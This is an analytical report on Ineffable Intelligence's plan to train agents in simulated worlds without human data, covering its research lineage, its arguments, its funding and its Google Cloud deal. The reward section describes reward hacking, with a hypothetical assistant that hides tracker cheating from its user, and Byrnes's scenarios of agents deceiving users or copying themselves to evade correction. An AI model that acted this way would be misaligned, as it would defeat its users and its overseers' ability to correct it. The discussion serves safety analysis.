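| 10 by 13 | 0.87 | −1 | −1 |

The threshold rises as the agent improves, just as opponents get stronger when an agent plays copies of itself. A threshold at the 50th percentile is like an opponent of equal strength, and one at the 75th is like a stronger opponent.

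Like AlphaZero, the agent combined the network with a tree search, which tries many possible sequences of moves before each choice. Ranked agents learned faster than unranked ones. They also did well against Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which often struggled to find any valid packing of 20 or more items in five minutes. Laterre and colleagues write that their method always beat the alternatives, but they also report that Gurobi found optimal packings for 10 items, which their method could at best have matched.

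The 75th-percentile threshold gave the best results in training, but the 50th was usually better when the team tested the networks without the search. On three-dimensional puzzles with 30 items, the networks scored 0.844 with the 50th percentile, 0.815 with the 75th and 0.770 without ranking. In two dimensions, the 75th-percentile networks did slightly worse than those trained without ranking at every size.

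The method also has trouble when some puzzles are much harder than others. An excellent answer to a hard puzzle may score below an average answer to an easy one, and the agent then gets a penalty for playing well. This hardly mattered for the packing puzzles, which were all of similar difficulty, but it would matter in a world with many kinds of task.

Ranked Reward fits Ineffable's plans in one respect, because it lets an agent improve without human examples or an opponent. It does not address the harder question of where the score comes from, which is easy to answer in packing because people can measure the container.

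### Jumanji

Five years later, Laterre was the last of 24 authors on the *Jumanji* paper (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a place that usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work. *Jumanji* is a free library of 22 environments, or simulated problems. Eleven involve routes and movement, such as planning deliveries for a fleet of vehicles, five involve packing or scheduling, and six are logic puzzles such as Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube.

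Jumanji differs from SEED RL mainly in where the games run. SEED RL kept them on CPUs, so observations and actions had to travel between the CPUs and the network at every step. Jumanji uses games written in JAX, a programming tool that lets them run on the same GPU or TPU as the network. Jumanji's training setup came from one of the Podracer designs.

In one environment, Connector, the agent joins pairs of points on a grid with wires that can't cross. Training an agent to reach 92% of the best possible result took about 11.5 hours on 8 TPU cores and 1.5 hours on 128, and would have taken weeks on a CPU.

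Users can also change how hard the problems are and how they start, which makes the library useful for testing whether an agent has learned something general. In a puzzle about finding the shortest route through a set of cities, for example, they can bunch the cities together instead of scattering them evenly, and see whether an agent trained on one layout can handle the other.

But these are small worlds with exact rules and obvious scores, and a standard agent still fell short of the best solutions in most of them. They are much simpler than the 3D worlds of XLand, which Czarnecki worked on. Simple worlds are easier to run fast, and nobody has yet shown that the same approach works for a world rich enough for an agent to learn physics or language in it.

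The choice of problems reflects InstaDeep's business. The company sells DeepPCB, which plans the wiring on circuit boards, a task similar to Connector. It has also worked on train scheduling with the German railway operator Deutsche Bahn and does research on proteins and DNA, BioNTech's field. As head of research, Laterre would have dealt with both scientists and paying customers. That experience is decent preparation for overseeing research engineering, the work of turning researchers' ideas into programs that run reliably.

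### What Ineffable is advertising for

Ineffable's vacancies give a little more evidence about its plans. Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* page links to them, and job boards copy the details. In mid-November 2026 one board, Fast AI Jobs, listed three London openings for a "member of technical staff", in research, platform and "Simulated Universes". It files the last under software engineering, so the company is apparently recruiting people specifically to build simulations.

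Rocketlist's *DevOps / Platform Engineer* summarises another advertisement, for someone to run clusters of machines and schedule work on GPUs at large scale. It names two scheduling programs, KAI Scheduler and Kueue, which decide which jobs get which chips and when. Any large AI company needs such scheduling, but reinforcement learning makes it more complicated because the system may have to divide chips between running simulations, choosing actions and updating the network, and a bad split leaves expensive chips idle. SEED RL's eight-core setup used two cores for choosing actions and six for training.

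The advertisement also asks for experience with Google Cloud. Ineffable agreed in June to rent Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs from Google Cloud, as Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. Espeholt's fastest published results used TPUs, so the same designs may not give the company the same speed-ups on GPUs.

The hires and the vacancies fit Silver's plan to train agents in simulations, but they don't show which kind of simulation the company will favour. Laterre's background suggests many small, fast problems and Czarnecki's suggests 3D worlds with several agents, though Ineffable could easily want both.

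The company has not published a description of any of its "universes". It hasn't said whether they will have realistic physics, how many agents will share one, or whether they will run on the same chips as the network. The name of the person in charge of the simulations is not public either. Laterre seems the most likely candidate, but Kahn's description of the job, overseeing research engineering, would also fit someone who never designed a world.

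## Can an AI reach superintelligence without human data?

Ineffable needs simulated worlds because its superlearner would have almost nothing else to learn from. Index Ventures summed up the reason when it invested: "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself". The longer argument comes from an April 2025 paper that Silver wrote at DeepMind with Richard Sutton, who has since cofounded Oak Lab. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI systems will soon learn mostly from what happens when they act. Together with what the company and its investors have said, the case for Ineffable goes roughly like this:

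- Useful human data is running out.
- A system that learns from human data will stay within human knowledge.
- An agent that learns from the consequences of its actions can go beyond it.
- People can build environments rich enough for such an agent to learn almost anything.
- People can specify rewards for open-ended goals, such as doing science.

If all of this is true, an agent with enough computing power might become superintelligent without human data. But an agent that starts from an LLM might get there sooner, so Ineffable is right to skip pretraining only if pretraining does more harm than good.

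### How much human data the paper allows

Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn "predominantly from experience", a weaker claim than Ineffable's investors make. Their main example of the new approach, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, started with proofs that people had written. They also praise DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning to train an LLM. In their plan for setting rewards, "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

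Huang and Lin call the paper Ineffable's "north star", although they also say the company will do no pretraining at all. The paper gives reasons to make experience the main source of learning, but hardly any to remove every other source.

A footnote in the paper makes the strict version harder to define. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. By the same logic, a superlearner could talk to people or find a library in its world and still be learning from experience. If Ineffable allowed that, its disagreement with the rest of the industry would mostly be about when a system encounters human knowledge.

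### What learning from experience would involve

Silver and Sutton describe four ways in which future agents would differ from the chatbots of early 2025.

They would learn from one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and change its advice if it wasn't working. It could also accept a bad week for a better year, whereas a system that aims only to give a good answer now has no reason to make that trade.

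This is hard to build. An LLM's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, normally stay fixed once people start using it. Updating them after each new example tends to damage what the model has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's August 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He would give every weight its own step size, so that most weights barely change with each new example. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses its initial variety during ordinary training. Khurram Javed, Oak Lab's other cofounder, thinks this would require training a new model from the beginning, since the step sizes have to be learned along with everything else.

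Silver and Sutton also imagine the agents acting directly on the world by running code, pointing telescopes and controlling robot arms in laboratories, as well as writing text for users. LLM agents already do much of this on computers.

The agents' rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. If an assistant suggests a cake recipe, an expert could read it and guess whether the cake will be good, or somebody could bake the cake, eat it and say how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of reward "grounded". They object to relying on the expert's guess because an agent can't discover a strange but excellent recipe if the expert always marks it down.

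Finally, the agents would plan using a learned "world model". Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would use this model to predict how the user's heart rate and sleep might change. It might also reason in some form more efficient than human language.

Silver and Sutton worry that an agent trained to copy human reasoning will copy human mistakes. They write that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past both ideas by testing them against the world. This is a good reason to run experiments but a poor reason to ignore earlier ideas. The physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had studied it first, and knowing exactly what it predicted helped them see where it failed.

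A company could build all four features on top of a pretrained model, so wanting them is not a reason to do without one.

### Is human data running out?

Human data is probably running out, at least in the sense that developers will soon have used most of the text they can easily get. The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of public human text. It projects that developers will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, according to The Next Web's *The industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’*.

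Silver and Sutton make a slightly different complaint, which is about the data that can improve an already strong system. That data could run out much earlier. Another million forum posts, for example, would do very little to improve a good model's advanced mathematics.

Most large developers have turned to synthetic data, training material that a program generates. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic collection of about 10 trillion, a thirtieth of Epoch's estimate for all public human text. Sutton considers this "a big mistake". Javed explains that somebody still has to decide which synthetic data is any good. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first have to find experts who understood the problem well enough to produce the right examples, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

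Experiments on synthetic data are more encouraging than Sutton's view of it. The Next Web cites a 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which models got worse when repeatedly trained on their own output. But Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, not when developers add it to their existing human data. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

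In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Genewein (2026) still lists scaling up models and data as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with technological paradigm shifts, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement. So at least one researcher at Silver's old laboratory doesn't treat the data shortage as ruling out further scaling.

A shortage of new text doesn't make the old text less useful. Once a company has used all 300 trillion tokens, it makes sense to look for another source of learning, but there is no obvious reason to discard the model it has already trained.

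### Go without human games

The best evidence for starting without human data comes from Silver's work on Go. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned to imitate human games and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Huang and Lin write that removing the human games raised the program's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000.

That makes the effect look much larger than it was, because another program came in between. These ratings come from the 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*.

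| Program | Started from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master had the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games. Master had already gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points, so most of the improvement came from better methods. The remaining 327 points correspond to winning about 87% of games, and AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. The human games may not explain all of that gap, because Master's designers had also chosen which features of the board it took as input.

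Still, a program that had never seen a human game became stronger than one that had, and Ineffable needs that result to hold more generally. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

Lightspeed prefers the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and which Go players would have dismissed. The firm says the move proved that a system could produce knowledge its designers lacked. But that version of AlphaGo had learned from human games, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) explains. The move is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a system past human knowledge, and also evidence that starting with human data doesn't prevent this.

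Go is also unusually easy to learn without human data. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and even two players moving at random will finish a game with a winner, so a program gets rewards from the start. In StarCraft II, where random actions achieve almost nothing, AlphaStar's agents did badly in short experiments without human replays.

### AlphaProof and the proofs of 2026

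Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof to show how far a system can get in mathematics by learning from experience. In 2024 AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A second DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks each step.

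By that count, people wrote only about a thousandth of its proofs, but they contributed more than the count suggests. In July 2024, DeepMind described AlphaProof as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It practised on about a million problems that people had written and a version of Gemini had translated into formal language. AlphaProof is an excellent example of learning mostly from experience, but it doesn't show what a system could do without human mathematics.

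LLM-based systems have since gone far beyond school contests. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's LLM (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

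A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had mostly received a single prompt for each problem. Human experts therefore had much less opportunity to supply the ideas.

These results are evidence against the claim that human data limits what an AI can discover. Silver and Sutton wrote that new theorems "cannot be captured by existing human data", which is true in the sense that nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. But they also wrote that human-centred reinforcement learning stops agents from going "beyond existing human knowledge", and a system that began by reading human mathematics has now gone beyond it. Lightspeed's profile of Ineffable gives theorems "we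 have not yet proved" as an example of the knowledge the company wants, and LLMs are already proving such theorems.

Silver could fairly reply that these systems do more than imitate, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning. Learning from experience may therefore have contributed a great deal to the proofs. If so, the proofs strongly support Silver and Sutton's prediction, and such results were a large part of what their paper predicted. But they are also evidence against doing without pretraining, because the same systems were pretrained and that evidently didn't stop them from producing the proofs.

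He could also say, perhaps correctly, that LLMs will be good at proving theorems in terms people already understand and bad at inventing new branches of mathematics. Mathematics is easier to check than most subjects, so success there may not carry over to biology or politics. But a system that had to rediscover numbers, calculus and 150 years of work on primes before it could start on the Riemann hypothesis would be at an enormous disadvantage, and nobody has shown that starting from scratch would have any benefit.

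A fair test would give two systems the same total computing power, pretrain only one of them, and compare them on something richer than a board game. Ineffable's approach would look much better if the system without pretraining started far behind and then overtook the other, as happened in Go, but no such result is public.

EQT Ventures' *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* offers evolution as a different kind of evidence. Evolution had no intelligence to imitate, yet it produced minds that do mathematics, which shows that intelligence can arise without imitation. However, it took billions of years and a planet, so we can infer little from it about whether a company could do the same with its limited time and resources.

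Evolution also didn't produce mathematics by itself. On the Sequoia podcast, Alfred Lin points out that human brains have changed very little in 10,000 years, while people have built up 10,000 years of knowledge that each generation can learn much faster than it could rediscover. This is one of the better arguments against Ineffable's approach, although Lin's firm co-led the investment in the company. Javed agrees that machines should learn from human culture, as part of their experience.

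### Can a simulation contain enough to learn from?

In 2025, Silver and Sutton called the period of AlphaGo and AlphaStar the "era of simulation" and wrote that its agents never made the jump from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of reality. They proposed experience of the real world as the remedy. Silver's company, Ineffable, nevertheless plans to put agents back into simulations, though it could later connect them to laboratories or robots.

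Sutton has become blunter. He and Javed defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. The world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't each hold a complete model of the other. A simulator can't fully model the world either. "The world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic," Sutton says on the podcast. As examples of what a simulation leaves out, he gives the wear in a robot's motors and what his interviewers are thinking about his company. He is answering questions about synthetic data in general and doesn't criticise Ineffable by name, but the argument applies to it.

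Sonya Huang, Lin's colleague and cohost, objects that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads. Javed replies that this takes a large team of engineers, who keep finding and correcting differences between the simulation and the road. He says agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves". An agent that has learned its own model of the world can correct that model when a prediction fails, whereas a simulator that people wrote stays wrong until somebody notices the error.

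Javed's reply shows that simulations are expensive to build and maintain, but it doesn't show that they fail. A driver who has practised in a crude simulator may still learn faster on a real road. An imperfect simulation could teach an agent how to explore, plan and remember, even if many of its facts were false. This is probably the most sensible hope for Ineffable's "universes".

It is harder to see how a simulation could teach an agent new physics. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaZero found strategies that people had missed for centuries, because nobody can work out all the consequences of those rules. But AlphaZero could not have discovered that the rules were wrong. If programmers build a world that follows Newton's laws, an agent might work out those laws, and perhaps some surprising consequences of them, but it will never find relativity, because nothing in that world behaves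 relativistically.

Inside a simulation, Huang and Lin's machine that "derives the laws of physics from first principles" would therefore mostly recover what its programmers had put in. That would be an extraordinary achievement for an agent that started with nothing, but it wouldn't be new knowledge. For that, the agent would need real experiments.

Some fields don't have this problem. In mathematics, and to a large extent in circuit design, people know the rules and want to know what follows from them. According to Lightspeed's profile, Ineffable's system will learn through "engineering environments", which might refer to fields like these. A system that made discoveries only in such fields could still be very valuable, but it would fall well short of the superlearner the company wants to build.

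Sutton says that in Go and formal mathematics, people already know exactly what each move does, so a program can plan ahead. But he sees no real example yet of a system that learns how its world works and then plans with what it has learned. That seems too strong, because Silver's MuZero learned to predict the results of its own moves well enough to play Go, chess and Atari games. Javed immediately makes the claim easier to defend by narrowing it to systems that discover their own abstractions, such as thinking of a trip as "take a flight" instead of as millions of small movements.

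Sutton and Ineffable disagree about more than simulators. Sutton, who is Silver's coauthor and strongly committed to reinforcement learning, doesn't seem to share the enthusiasm of Silver's investors for starting from nothing. He says there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and he expects future robots to start as copies of earlier robots instead of learning everything again. He thinks LLMs rely too heavily on what people have written, but his main complaint is that their weights stop changing. Javed also has no objection to pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

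### Choosing what to reward

Even if Ineffable builds a rich enough world, it would still have to decide what the agent should try to achieve there. Silver and Sutton think the real world is full of possible rewards, including costs, exam results, energy use and crop yields. An agent looking for a stronger material could earn reward for the material's strength in a simulator, and one working on climate change could earn reward for lower carbon dioxide levels.

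They also mention an idea that Silver, Sutton and two colleagues put forward in the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*: even a simple goal may require many abilities if the environment is complicated enough. An animal that only wants food may have to learn to see, move, remember places and predict what other animals will do. On this view, an agent might learn language and physics while pursuing another goal, so nobody would need to invent a separate reward for either.

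An agent might also never learn physics, because it will do so only if physics helps it earn reward and nothing easier works as well. An agent told to find a strong material in a simulator might discover a new alloy, or it might discover a bug that gives an impossible material a very high score. Researchers call the second outcome, in which the agent earns a high reward without doing what people wanted, specification gaming or reward hacking.

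Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of the boat-racing game Coast Runners, in which an agent collected points by driving in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. People could see what had gone wrong and change the reward, but a much more capable agent may find ways to score that people don't notice or can't stop.

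Silver and Sutton's answer is to let users shape the reward. A user might ask for help with fitness, and a neural network would turn that into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward. In what they call bi-level optimisation, the agent tries to improve the measurements, while a slower process tries to please the user by changing which measurements count. If an agent began turning everything into paperclips, people would show alarm and the reward would change before the agent had gone too far.

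In a made-up example of how this could help and how it could fail, an assistant earns one point for every 1,000 steps on the user's tracker. After complaints about cheating, the system changes the rule so that the assistant earns nothing when the user rates it below 5 out of 10. Byrnes suggested the tracker trick.

| What the assistant does | Steps recorded | User's rating | Reward at first | Reward after the change |
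|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user | 8,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Attaches the tracker to a paint shaker | 50,000 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Does the same, but hides it from the user | 50,000 | 9 | 50 | 50 |

The feedback works against cheating that the user can see, but it also makes hidden cheating the best remaining strategy. A user who discovers the hidden cheating could complain and get the rule changed again, so the method may be good enough while assistants are bad at hiding things. It becomes less reliable as they get better at it.

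Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of this kind of agent, thinks the proposal would fail completely if the agent were capable enough. He argues that a clever way of choosing among rewards won't help if every available reward leads to dangerous behaviour, and he calls the range of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He adds that if the real goal is the user's satisfaction, the agent can try to get it by deceiving, threatening or manipulating the user. He says the paper's description is vague and that he may have misunderstood some of it.

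He also describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect reward. Agents choose plans using a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in situations unlike those they trained on. Usually an agent corrects the estimate after trying a plan and getting less reward than predicted. But if the agent's plan was to copy itself onto other computers or rewrite its own reward, the correction comes too late.

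Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. Their brain's reward system would favour the drug because it would feel good, but they avoid it because they predict what it would do to them. Most people would call that wise, but from the reward designer's point of view, the agent has started protecting its current aims against the reward that was supposed to shape them.

His argument is especially relevant to a company that wants to avoid pretraining. An LLM learns to write what people write, so it picks up human habits, including a lot of politeness and cooperation. An agent trained only by reward would not start with those habits. It would learn that people exist and how they react, but it would have no reason to care about them beyond their effect on its score. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that the rewards of such agents are written in code rather than natural language,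 which makes it harder to convey what people mean.

If Byrnes is right, pretraining helps with safety as well as ability, and Ineffable would be giving up both benefits. The safety benefit may be shrinking for LLMs too. Byrnes wrote in April 2025 that LLMs got most of their abilities from pretraining, but that bad behaviour was already increasing as developers added more reinforcement learning.

Some of his conclusions go further than his arguments. He says that unless someone invents new techniques, people should be "all-but-certain" that a powerful agent of this kind that seems nice is only pretending. His examples show many ways a reward can go wrong, but they can't show that every reward Silver might come up with would. He himself thinks a good solution probably exists.

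One reader replied to Byrnes that companies may have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that cheats at its training tasks won't learn to do anything useful. Byrnes expects companies to keep fixing misbehaving agents for a while by switching them off and changing the reward. He thinks this will stop working once agents can plan well enough to anticipate it and hide their misbehavior, and by then years of successful fixes may have made everyone too confident. That worry seems reasonable even if his worst outcome is much less likely than he thinks.

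### What Silver and his company have said about safety

Byrnes notes that Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On a DeepMind podcast before he started the company, Silver discussed using people's distress as a signal to change an agent's goals. He said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers," and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

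Silver and Sutton are also fairly open about the risks in the 2025 paper. They write that agents which pursue long-term goals by themselves give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They also expect three benefits. Agents could adapt to unexpected events such as a hardware failure. People could correct a bad reward gradually, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". And the time it takes to learn from the physical world, for example by running a drug trial, might slow any runaway improvement.

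That last benefit mostly disappears if the agents operate in simulations, which can run much faster than real time. But simulations let a company watch an agent misbehave without anybody getting hurt. This helps only if the agent behaves the same way outside the simulation and the company keeps it from reaching real computers in the meantime.

Ineffable has said very little in public. It has apparently not published a safety policy, or explained how it would test its agents or what would make it stop an experiment.

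Its investors offer some reassurance but few details. Index Ventures says it "pushed hard on governance" and on Silver's long-term plans, and was satisfied with his answers, but doesn't say what they were. Sovereign AI's announcement quotes the minister for AI and online safety, who praises Silver and mentions no safety conditions on the government's investment. Such conditions may exist in private contracts. Knowing whether they do would be useful, because a state investor that also provides supercomputers is better placed than most to ask for them.

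## The money, the computing power and the people who manage them

Training a superlearner in simulated worlds would take an enormous amount of computing power. Heather Gorham and Chris Apps, the two Ineffable cofounders who are not researchers by trade, do much of the work of finding that computing power, paying for it and keeping the research on schedule.

### The April funding round

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, a start-up's first sizeable investment, which is often a few million dollars to support a handful of people while they build a product. Muvija M (2026) reported for Reuters that Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round and that Nvidia and Google took part. According to EQT Ventures, which also invested, other investors included Index Ventures, DST Global, BOND, Evantic, Flying Fish and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research. The British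 state invested through the British Business Bank, a development bank it owns, and the Sovereign AI Fund.

The $5.1 billion valuation included the new money, as Cooley confirmed, so the investors bought about 22% of the company. This fits reports from February that valued the company at about $4 billion before the investment, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. If the $5.1 billion had excluded the new money, the investors would have bought about 18% (1.1 ÷ 6.2).

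Only two investors' contributions are public. The British Business Bank put in $20 million, which would buy about 0.4% of the company. Nvidia's venture arm put in at least $250 million, or about 5%, according to Quartz (2026), which cites The Next Web. Together they account for about a quarter of the round.

The Sovereign AI Fund has not published the amount it contributed on top of the bank's $20 million. Sovereign AI also offers the start-ups it backs visa help and access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers. That support could easily be worth more than the cash to a company that recruits abroad and needs a lot of chips.

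### How a small Seattle firm invested first

Flying Fish's route to Silver began with Phaidra, a Seattle start-up whose founders included two former DeepMind engineers. Flying Fish became one of its first investors in 2020, and the engineers introduced the firm to other AI researchers in London. Frank Chang, Flying Fish's managing director, told GeekWire that the firm then hosted so many dinners there that guests discussed them in a WhatsApp group for former DeepMind staff.

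Gorham approached Silver first. Kahn dates the approach to early 2024, citing GeekWire. GeekWire's article gives no year, but it places the approach after Silver's paper on the "era of experience", which he and Sutton published in April 2025. The Next Web combines the two versions, reporting that Gorham wrote to Silver about the paper in early 2024, more than a year before it was published.

The approach probably came in spring 2025 or later, because Kahn and The Next Web both rely on GeekWire, which got the story from Chang. Gorham might also have contacted Silver about something else in 2024, but nobody has reported that. If the later date is right, Flying Fish wrote its first cheque at most about eight months after its first message, whereas The Next Web's account implies a gap of roughly two years. The "years of relationship-building" GeekWire describes would then refer mostly to the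 firm's contacts in London, not to Silver.

When Flying Fish wrote that first cheque, around the end of December, George Rose was probably still running the company on paper.

The value of that investment depends heavily on its terms, which are private. If Flying Fish paid $2 million for shares when the company was worth $100 million, it got 2%, which the April round would have reduced to about 1.6%, worth $80 million. But first investors often pay in advance for shares they will receive in the next round, at a discount to the price other investors pay. With a 20% discount, the same $2 million would have bought shares worth $2.5 million.

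Flying Fish invested again in April, writing the largest cheque in its ten-year history. Chang wouldn't tell GeekWire the amount. F4 Fund, a directory of investors, puts the firm's usual cheque at between $250,000 and $2 million and the total it manages at $132 million. At the April price, $2 million would have bought 0.04% of Ineffable. A $20 million cheque would have bought 0.4% but used 15% of the money the firm manages, which is a lot to risk on one company without a product.

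Flying Fish therefore raised much of the money through a special purpose vehicle, a separate fund that makes a single investment. Its investors choose to invest in Ineffable, so Flying Fish's other clients don't have to carry that risk. The law firm Goodwin (2026) confirms that it advised Flying Fish, Evantic and BOND on the round.

Chang invested believing that LLMs can't reach superintelligence and that Ineffable would be worth far more than $5 billion if its own method did. A small chance of an enormous return can justify a venture investment, so the size of the round doesn't show that the investors thought Ineffable would probably succeed.

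By late April Gorham had moved to Ineffable, where she works on computing power and fundraising as well as operations. The first two are closely connected, because the deal a company like this negotiates for computing power largely determines how soon it must raise more money. If Ineffable rented 10,000 of the newest graphics chips at $5 an hour each, which is only a guess at the price, running them all year would cost about $440 million. At that rate the whole seed round would last two and a half years, with nothing left for salaries.

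### Why learning from experience takes so much computing

Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence said in June that systems that learn from experience need "enormous computational scale" because they have to generate, evaluate and learn from that experience in real time. Google has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells computing power, but AlphaStar's training, which Vinyals and colleagues describe in detail, illustrates the scale involved.

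Each of the 12 agents in AlphaStar's league had its own set of machines for running games, choosing actions and updating the network.

| Work | For one agent | For all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Games running at the same time | 16,000 | 192,000 |
| CPU cores running the games | About 4,200 | About 50,000 |
| TPU cores choosing actions | 128 | 1,536 |
| TPU cores updating the network | 128 | 1,536 |

Half of the TPU cores and nearly all of the CPU cores were used to produce experience. A company that pretrains an LLM can use almost all of its chips to update the network.

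AlphaStar's league ran for 44 days and used about 3.2 million TPU core-hours, 26 times as many as the search for Disco103. At assumed prices of $1 per TPU core-hour and one cent per CPU core-hour, the run would cost about $3.8 million, around a third of one per cent of Ineffable's seed round. The company could easily afford to repeat AlphaStar, so it is presumably planning something much larger, or many experiments.

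Several parts of Ineffable's plan would increase the computing power it needs. An agent that starts without human games will probably need far more experience than AlphaStar did. Searching for new update rules, as Oh has done, would also require training a population of agents. More detailed worlds also take more computing power to run. A StarCraft game needed about a quarter of a CPU core. If a realistic physical world needed four cores, running 16,000 copies would take 64,000 cores for a single agent.

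None of this proves that Ineffable's method needs more computing power than an LLM does. Pretraining a leading model is also extremely expensive, and LLM developers now pay for a lot of reinforcement learning too. The kind of computing differs more clearly, because simulations often need many ordinary processors with fast connections to the chips that run the neural network.

### The Google Cloud agreement

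Google Cloud and Ineffable announced their agreement on 16 June 2026 at a Google Cloud conference in London. Adshead reported it the same day, as did Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Kahn's date of July is therefore wrong. The Next Web repeated the July date in September, although Stanciuc had covered the announcement for the site in June.

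Under the agreement, Ineffable will use "one of the largest clusters" of A5X machines, which Google rents out. They contain Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet-sized system that links 72 Rubin graphics chips and 36 Vera CPUs so closely that they can work almost as one computer. Each Vera CPU has 88 cores, so a cabinet has 3,168, about three-quarters of the number one AlphaStar agent used to run its games. The new cores are much faster than those of 2019, but a company with demanding simulations might still need to rent extra CPUs.

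The announcement doesn't give the price, the number of chips, the length of the contract or the location of the data centre. "One of the largest" also means little without a number, since A5X was new and few customers could have had a large cluster of it. Sequoia Capital's profile page for investor Sonya Huang goes further and says Silver is working "on the world's first Vera Rubin cluster". Google and Ineffable didn't make that claim in their announcement.

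According to the announcement, Google Cloud is Ineffable's "preferred" partner, although Adshead called it the exclusive one. "Preferred" leaves Ineffable free to use other suppliers, and it may well do so, since Sovereign AI has already offered it time on British supercomputers.

Gorham helped secure the agreement, according to Kahn. The Next Web attributes this to her LinkedIn profile, so it may be her own description.

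### Google's several roles

Google used to employ Silver and four of the six cofounders. It also owns part of Ineffable and rents computers to the company, and Google DeepMind competes with Ineffable to build more capable AI.

Google gains as an investor if Ineffable becomes more valuable, and it earns money as a supplier whether or not the research works, as long as Ineffable can pay. If reinforcement learning without human data turns out to be better than Google's own approach, Google will still own part of the company that proved it. Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on the investment, confirms that Google invested but doesn't say how much.

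This arrangement is common in the industry. Google has also invested in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and competes with it through Gemini. Another neolab, Thinking Machines, has rented computing power from Google since 2025, according to Google Cloud (2026).

One objection is that the money goes round in a circle. Google and Nvidia invest cash in Ineffable, Ineffable pays Google for computing, and Google buys chips from Nvidia. The two suppliers' sales then look like independent demand, even though they funded some of it. They might also accept a high valuation because they expect to get part of their investment back as revenue.

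That concern is weaker here because Sequoia and Lightspeed, which don't sell chips or cloud computing, led the round, and lead investors normally negotiate the price. But if Nvidia did put in $250 million, a supplier provided nearly a quarter of the money, and Google's share would add to that.

Ineffable also depends on Google, a competitor, for computing power it can't work without. Google could give Gemini priority when chips are scarce, or charge more when the contract ends. It would know how much computing power Ineffable uses, and as a shareholder it may receive regular financial reports. This information wouldn't normally reveal Ineffable's research, and cloud contracts generally restrict what a supplier can do with a customer's data.

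Using Nvidia's chips makes this dependence less serious. Many companies rent them out, so Ineffable could move to another supplier without rewriting most of its programs. Switching would have been harder if Ineffable had built everything around Google's own TPUs, even though Espeholt knows them well.

### Gorham's interests in the company and its investor

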